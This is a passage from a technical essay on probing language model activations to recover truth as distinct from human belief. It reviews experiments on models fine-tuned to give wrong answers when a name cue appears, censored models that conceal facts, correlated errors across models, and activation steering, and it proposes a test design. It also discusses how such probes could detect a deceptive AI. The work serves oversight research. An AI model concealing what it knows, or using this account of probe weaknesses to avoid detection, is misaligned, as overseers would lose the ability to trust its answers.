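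A network may also represent agents who know more than people do. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a very capable system would model other capable systems, including ones almost identical to itself that are mistaken about the question at hand. Such an agent would be confident on questions that no human can answer, so Burns's test would not exclude it. Burns considered a related case in which the network represents what a deceptive AI would say. He suggested that a liar has to keep track of the lie, so a researcher should be able to predict where the deceptive and honest agents disagree more easily from the deceptive agent's representations than from the honest one's. That method would not detect an agent that is honestly mistaken.

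There is little direct evidence for either side. Farquhar and colleagues tried to show that contrast-consistent search can recover other agents' beliefs, using statements associated with a political stance and its mistakes. Their probes were mostly inconsistent and had low accuracy, but they still thought their hypothesis was probably correct. Burns guessed that the networks of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true". If he was right, those networks had no separate $M$ to find.

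Roger estimated that it would take at least 20 bits to choose among the combinations of his twenty perpendicular probes. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so 20 well-chosen labels could in principle supply 20 bits. Any researcher could collect 20 labels, so the number of candidates is a smaller obstacle than getting labels for sentences on which the candidates disagree.

### Networks trained to make known errors

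A researcher who builds an error into a network knows exactly where the network's output and the truth differ. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with correct labels and labels that follow a plausible but faulty rule. For addition, the faulty rule labels a sum correct when its first digit is one too high, as in 41 + 22 = 73. Under another rule, two sentences contradict each other if the second contains a word like "not".

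They then fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty one when it contained "Bob", so each model learned both ways of answering.

A probe fitted to Alice's answers could have learned either of two things, the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give. These match in all of Alice's prompts and differ in many of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues tested probes under several kinds of transfer:

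- from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and from Bob's to Alice's;
- from Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a dataset) to her hard ones (the hardest quarter);
- from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, which combines both changes.

Each probe's score was the share of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's that it recovered. A score of 0% means that the probe did no better than one fitted to Bob's labels, and 100% means that it did as well as one fitted to the correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when it transferred from Alice's prompts to Bob's, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than any in the fitting data. In the harder test, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the 0% reference and 0.87 for the 100% reference.

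The correct answers were still in the activations. Probes fitted with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer whoever the prompt named, while probes on late layers sometimes matched the network's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieves 95% of its best performance above chance on the fitting data. That rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so a researcher could apply it before looking at any untrustworthy answers.

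Methods without labels did worse when their search included untrustworthy prompts, which is where a panel would need them. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it searched only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it searched all the prompts, including Bob's. Principal components recovered 54% and 36%. Including the untrustworthy prompts probably made other features more prominent, such as who was answering. On Mistral 7B, mixing ten or more differently worded templates reduced the share that contrast-consistent search recovered from 67% to about zero. Ending every template with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised it back to 52%.

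These results are good evidence that a network's activations can hold a correct answer that its output contradicts, and that a probe fitted to easy, trusted cases can often find it. They are weaker evidence about human belief. Each model had learned most of the correct answers before the fine-tuning, which added a simple rule tied to one name. A real misconception comes from a great deal of training text, is not tied to a keyword, and may itself have become the network's belief $M$. Bob's errors also differ from ordinary human errors. A competent person would agree with Alice on most of the questions, so a probe for that person's answers would look just as good as a probe for truth.

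A newer approach uses networks that conceal information without the experimenters having trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fits truthfulness probes to Chinese language models, including Qwen3 32B, and chooses the layer and instruction wording by testing many combinations. Censorship is more realistic than Bob because it was part of how the developers prepared the model for use. It still mainly concerns the difference between $M$ and the output. A censored model may have learned the facts from uncensored text, but a model is less likely to have learned the truth about a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

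### A second network

Probes on a second network cannot share the first network's internal errors, though they may share errors that both networks learned from the same text. Suppose three networks hold the same misconceptions about 5% of sentences and err independently on 10% of the rest. A probe that perfectly reads one network's belief is right on 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of sentences. Two such probes on different networks agree on 82.9% of sentences, and the formula for three sources then gives an estimated accuracy of 90.6%. Three such probes on a single network would always agree, which gives an estimate of 100%. Using three networks instead of one therefore removes about two thirds of the overestimate, and the rest comes from the shared misconceptions.

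Measurements of language models' answers suggest that different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Some of this reflects common ancestry. Two Llama models, one of which builds on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the most accurate networks for a panel would tend to make it less diverse.

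Voting may not improve accuracy when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark about Colombian law, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

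Forecasting questions are a useful check because events determine their answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions. By the formula for effective votes, three forecasters with this correlation count as 1.2 independent ones. The usual correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to an earlier study that the paper cites. However, this comparison overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, their errors are identical whatever happens, so part of any correlation comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted. A fair comparison would use human and machine forecasts of the same questions, made with the same information.

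Some errors are specific to one network. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original in meaning. As models grew, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors resemble firm mistaken beliefs, and they are harder for probes to detect. With probes fitted and tested on the same dataset, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions was 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for the others.

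Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is compatible with the high agreement in the other studies, which considered only questions that both models got wrong and mostly offered a fixed set of answers. If Llama were wrong on a quarter of Qwen's self-consistent errors and repeated Qwen's answer on two fifths of those, the overlap would also be about 10%. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open but list common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. The overlapping errors are the most likely to come from such misconceptions, and a second network of this kind would not expose them.

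To use the difference between networks, Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to another model, the verifier, and fitted a second probe to the verifier's activations. The final score was a weighted average of the two probes, with weights chosen on labelled validation data. For self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 on science questions and from 0.79 to 0.85 on trivia. They also compared verifiers for the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

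| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The gain from the large verifiers comes almost entirely from using a better network. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the original probe no weight. The two small verifiers are more informative about independence because their probes performed equally well alone. The verifier from a different family added 0.020 to the AUROC, compared with 0.011 for the one from the same family. This suggests that a different developer's network supplies some independent evidence, but the difference is small and comes from a single dataset.

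A network trained on something other than human writing, such as instrument readings, would be a better way to separate truth from human belief, but it would be harder to use because it would have no activations for most of the sentences in question.

### Interventions on activations

A probe can show that a feature is present in the activations without showing that the network uses it. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the network's answers change. This test could help separate truth from human belief if truth had a causal role that a record of human opinion lacked.

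In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first located where Meta's LLaMA-2 models might store truth. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements that moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" fell into three groups, located at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They took the group at the end of the statement to hold the truth of the whole statement and fitted probes there.

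They then shifted these activations while the model judged statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", having fitted most of the probes to statements about other topics. An effect of 0 means that the shift changed nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as real true ones, or the reverse. These are the effects for probes fitted to statements about cities with their negations, and to a set of ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word:

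| Fitting data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

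The three methods fitted to the cities dataset classify the Spanish statements about equally well, yet their causal effects on the 13B model differ by a factor of nearly three, so a direction can be good for reading a feature without being good for changing it. Logistic regression chooses weights that avoid noise, so shifting activations along them also causes changes that don't match the typical difference between true and false statements.

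The direction in the fourth row came from text with no truth value and classifies true and false statements poorly in general, but shifting along it changed the model's verdicts about as much as some truth probes did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because the probability that the 70B model assigns to these Spanish statements correlates with their truth at 0.95, so shifting along a likelihood direction can have a similar effect to shifting along a truth direction. On negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation is −0.89, and the likelihood probes classify worse than chance. Likelihood can therefore pass a causal test that uses only items on which it coincides with truth. The same problem could arise with human belief, which coincides with truth on all of Marks and Tegmark's statements because they chose simple and uncontroversial ones. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish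 truth from "commonly believed".

Even on items where truth $Y$ and human belief $H$ differ, a causal test could favour $H$. Suppose that the activations are $h = aY + bH + \varepsilon$, as in the earlier derivation, and that the network's answer depends on the score $u^\top h$. Changing $H$ from −1 to +1 adds $2b$ to the activations and changes the score by $2u^\top b$, while the same change in $Y$ changes the score by $2u^\top a$. A network trained to predict human text may answer as people would, so $u^\top b$ could be larger than $u^\top a$. If $u^\top a$ is 0.3 and $u^\top b$ is 0.7, the change in belief moves the score by 1.4 and the change in truth moves it by 0.6. A researcher who chose the direction with the largest causal effect on the score would then choose human belief.

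A better test would ask about consequences that differ between truth and belief. In the story about Noor's milk pitcher, shifting the activations along the direction for the actual contents should change the network's answer about whether a customer with an almond allergy falls ill. Shifting them along the direction for Noor's belief should change its answer about what she tells the customer. For the capital of Australia, the corresponding questions are where a visitor should go to see parliament and what most people would answer in a quiz. If one direction changes only the first kind of answer and another changes only the second, the network represents the facts and people's beliefs separately. Farquhar and colleagues similarly ask whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, could identify truth by structural differences between its representation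 and those of other consistent features.

Even a clean result would separate $H$ from $M$ but not $M$ from $Y$, because an intervention can show how the network uses a belief, while whether the belief is correct depends on the world outside the network. The judgement that Yang and Jia shifted, for instance, was the model's own and could be wrong.

### A test on sentences where people are wrong

With these methods, researchers still need labelled sentences on which truth and human belief differ. With such a set, they can directly measure what a panel of probes reads and how much the probes' errors overlap.

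1. *Fix the panel.* Choose the probes, layers, tokens, wordings, thresholds and method of pooling before looking at any test label, and settle each probe's flip on separate easy anchors. The layer rule of Mallen and colleagues is suitable because it uses only the fitting data. If the fitting and test sentences have different formats, check the probes in the new format first. Sturgeon and colleagues did this when they applied a probe fitted to plain text to prompts in chat format.
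2. *Collect sentences in four classes:* true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, false and disbelieved. Two hundred of each would be enough to measure a probe's accuracy in a class to within a few percentage points.
3. *Measure human belief.* Ask a sample of the relevant people to label the sentences, instead of assuming what they think.
4. *Take truth from outside those people's judgement,* by calculation, from records or from later events.
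5. *Add simple rivals.* Include a classifier that sees only the words, the probability that the network assigns to each sentence, and probes with random weights.
6. *Measure the error correlations given $Y$,* separately for true and false sentences, and then again within each of the four classes.

The second and fourth steps are the hard ones. TruthfulQA is one possible source, but some of its answers are disputed or change with time, such as which countries' people work longer hours than Mexicans, and the training text contains corrections of well-known errors. New puzzles with a tempting wrong answer avoid these problems. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 1.30 euros together and the bat costs 1 euro more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 30 cents, but it costs 15. Because the network may recognise a famous puzzle, the researcher would need to vary the structure as well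 as the numbers. Forecasting questions that closed after the network's training are another source, with the crowd's recorded forecasts as $H$.

The word-only classifier in the fifth step guards against probes that succeed through phrasing. *How High Is 0.6* (2026) applies such a check to Marks and Tegmark's probes. When the fitting data were statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and the test was on Spanish words, the word-only classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the probes on the 13B and 70B models both scored 0.97, which is strong evidence that the probes read more than wording. But when the fitting data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" ones, the word-only classifier scored 0 and the 13B probe scored 0.07, so that probe had learned something that reverses when the comparison reverses.

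For the sixth step, write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for two probes' error rates among sentences with the same true label, and $e_{12}$ for the share of those sentences that both get wrong. The correlation of their errors is

$$r = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The four classes are equally large in the test but not in ordinary text, and this changes $r$. A panel that reads $H$ with 10% slips has an error correlation of 0.64 if people are wrong about half the sentences and 0.53 if they are wrong about a fifth. The researcher should therefore weight each class by how common it is, or report results for several assumed frequencies if that is unknown. With people right about 80% of sentences, the test would distinguish four kinds of panel:

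| What the probes read, with 10% slips | Accuracy where people are right | Accuracy where people are wrong | Error correlation given $Y$ | Error correlation given $Y$ and $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Human belief | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Truth or human belief, each at random half the time | 90% | 50% | 0.17 | 0 |
| A network belief that is right 80% of the time, regardless of $H$ | 74% | 74% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

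The second and fourth panels have the same overall accuracy, 74%, and the same error correlation given $Y$, but they need different remedies. In the second, the correlation disappears when $H$ is held fixed, so a model with human belief as a second hidden factor could in principle account for it. In the fourth, the correlation remains, so probes on another network would be more useful. Real panels will probably mix these patterns, and the last column measures how much of the shared error human belief does not explain.

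The forecasting questions are worth analyzing separately because they are the only items in the test on which expert belief and truth can differ. No expert knew their outcomes when the network was trained. For misconceptions and puzzles, some people already know the right answer, so a panel could score well by reading expert opinion.
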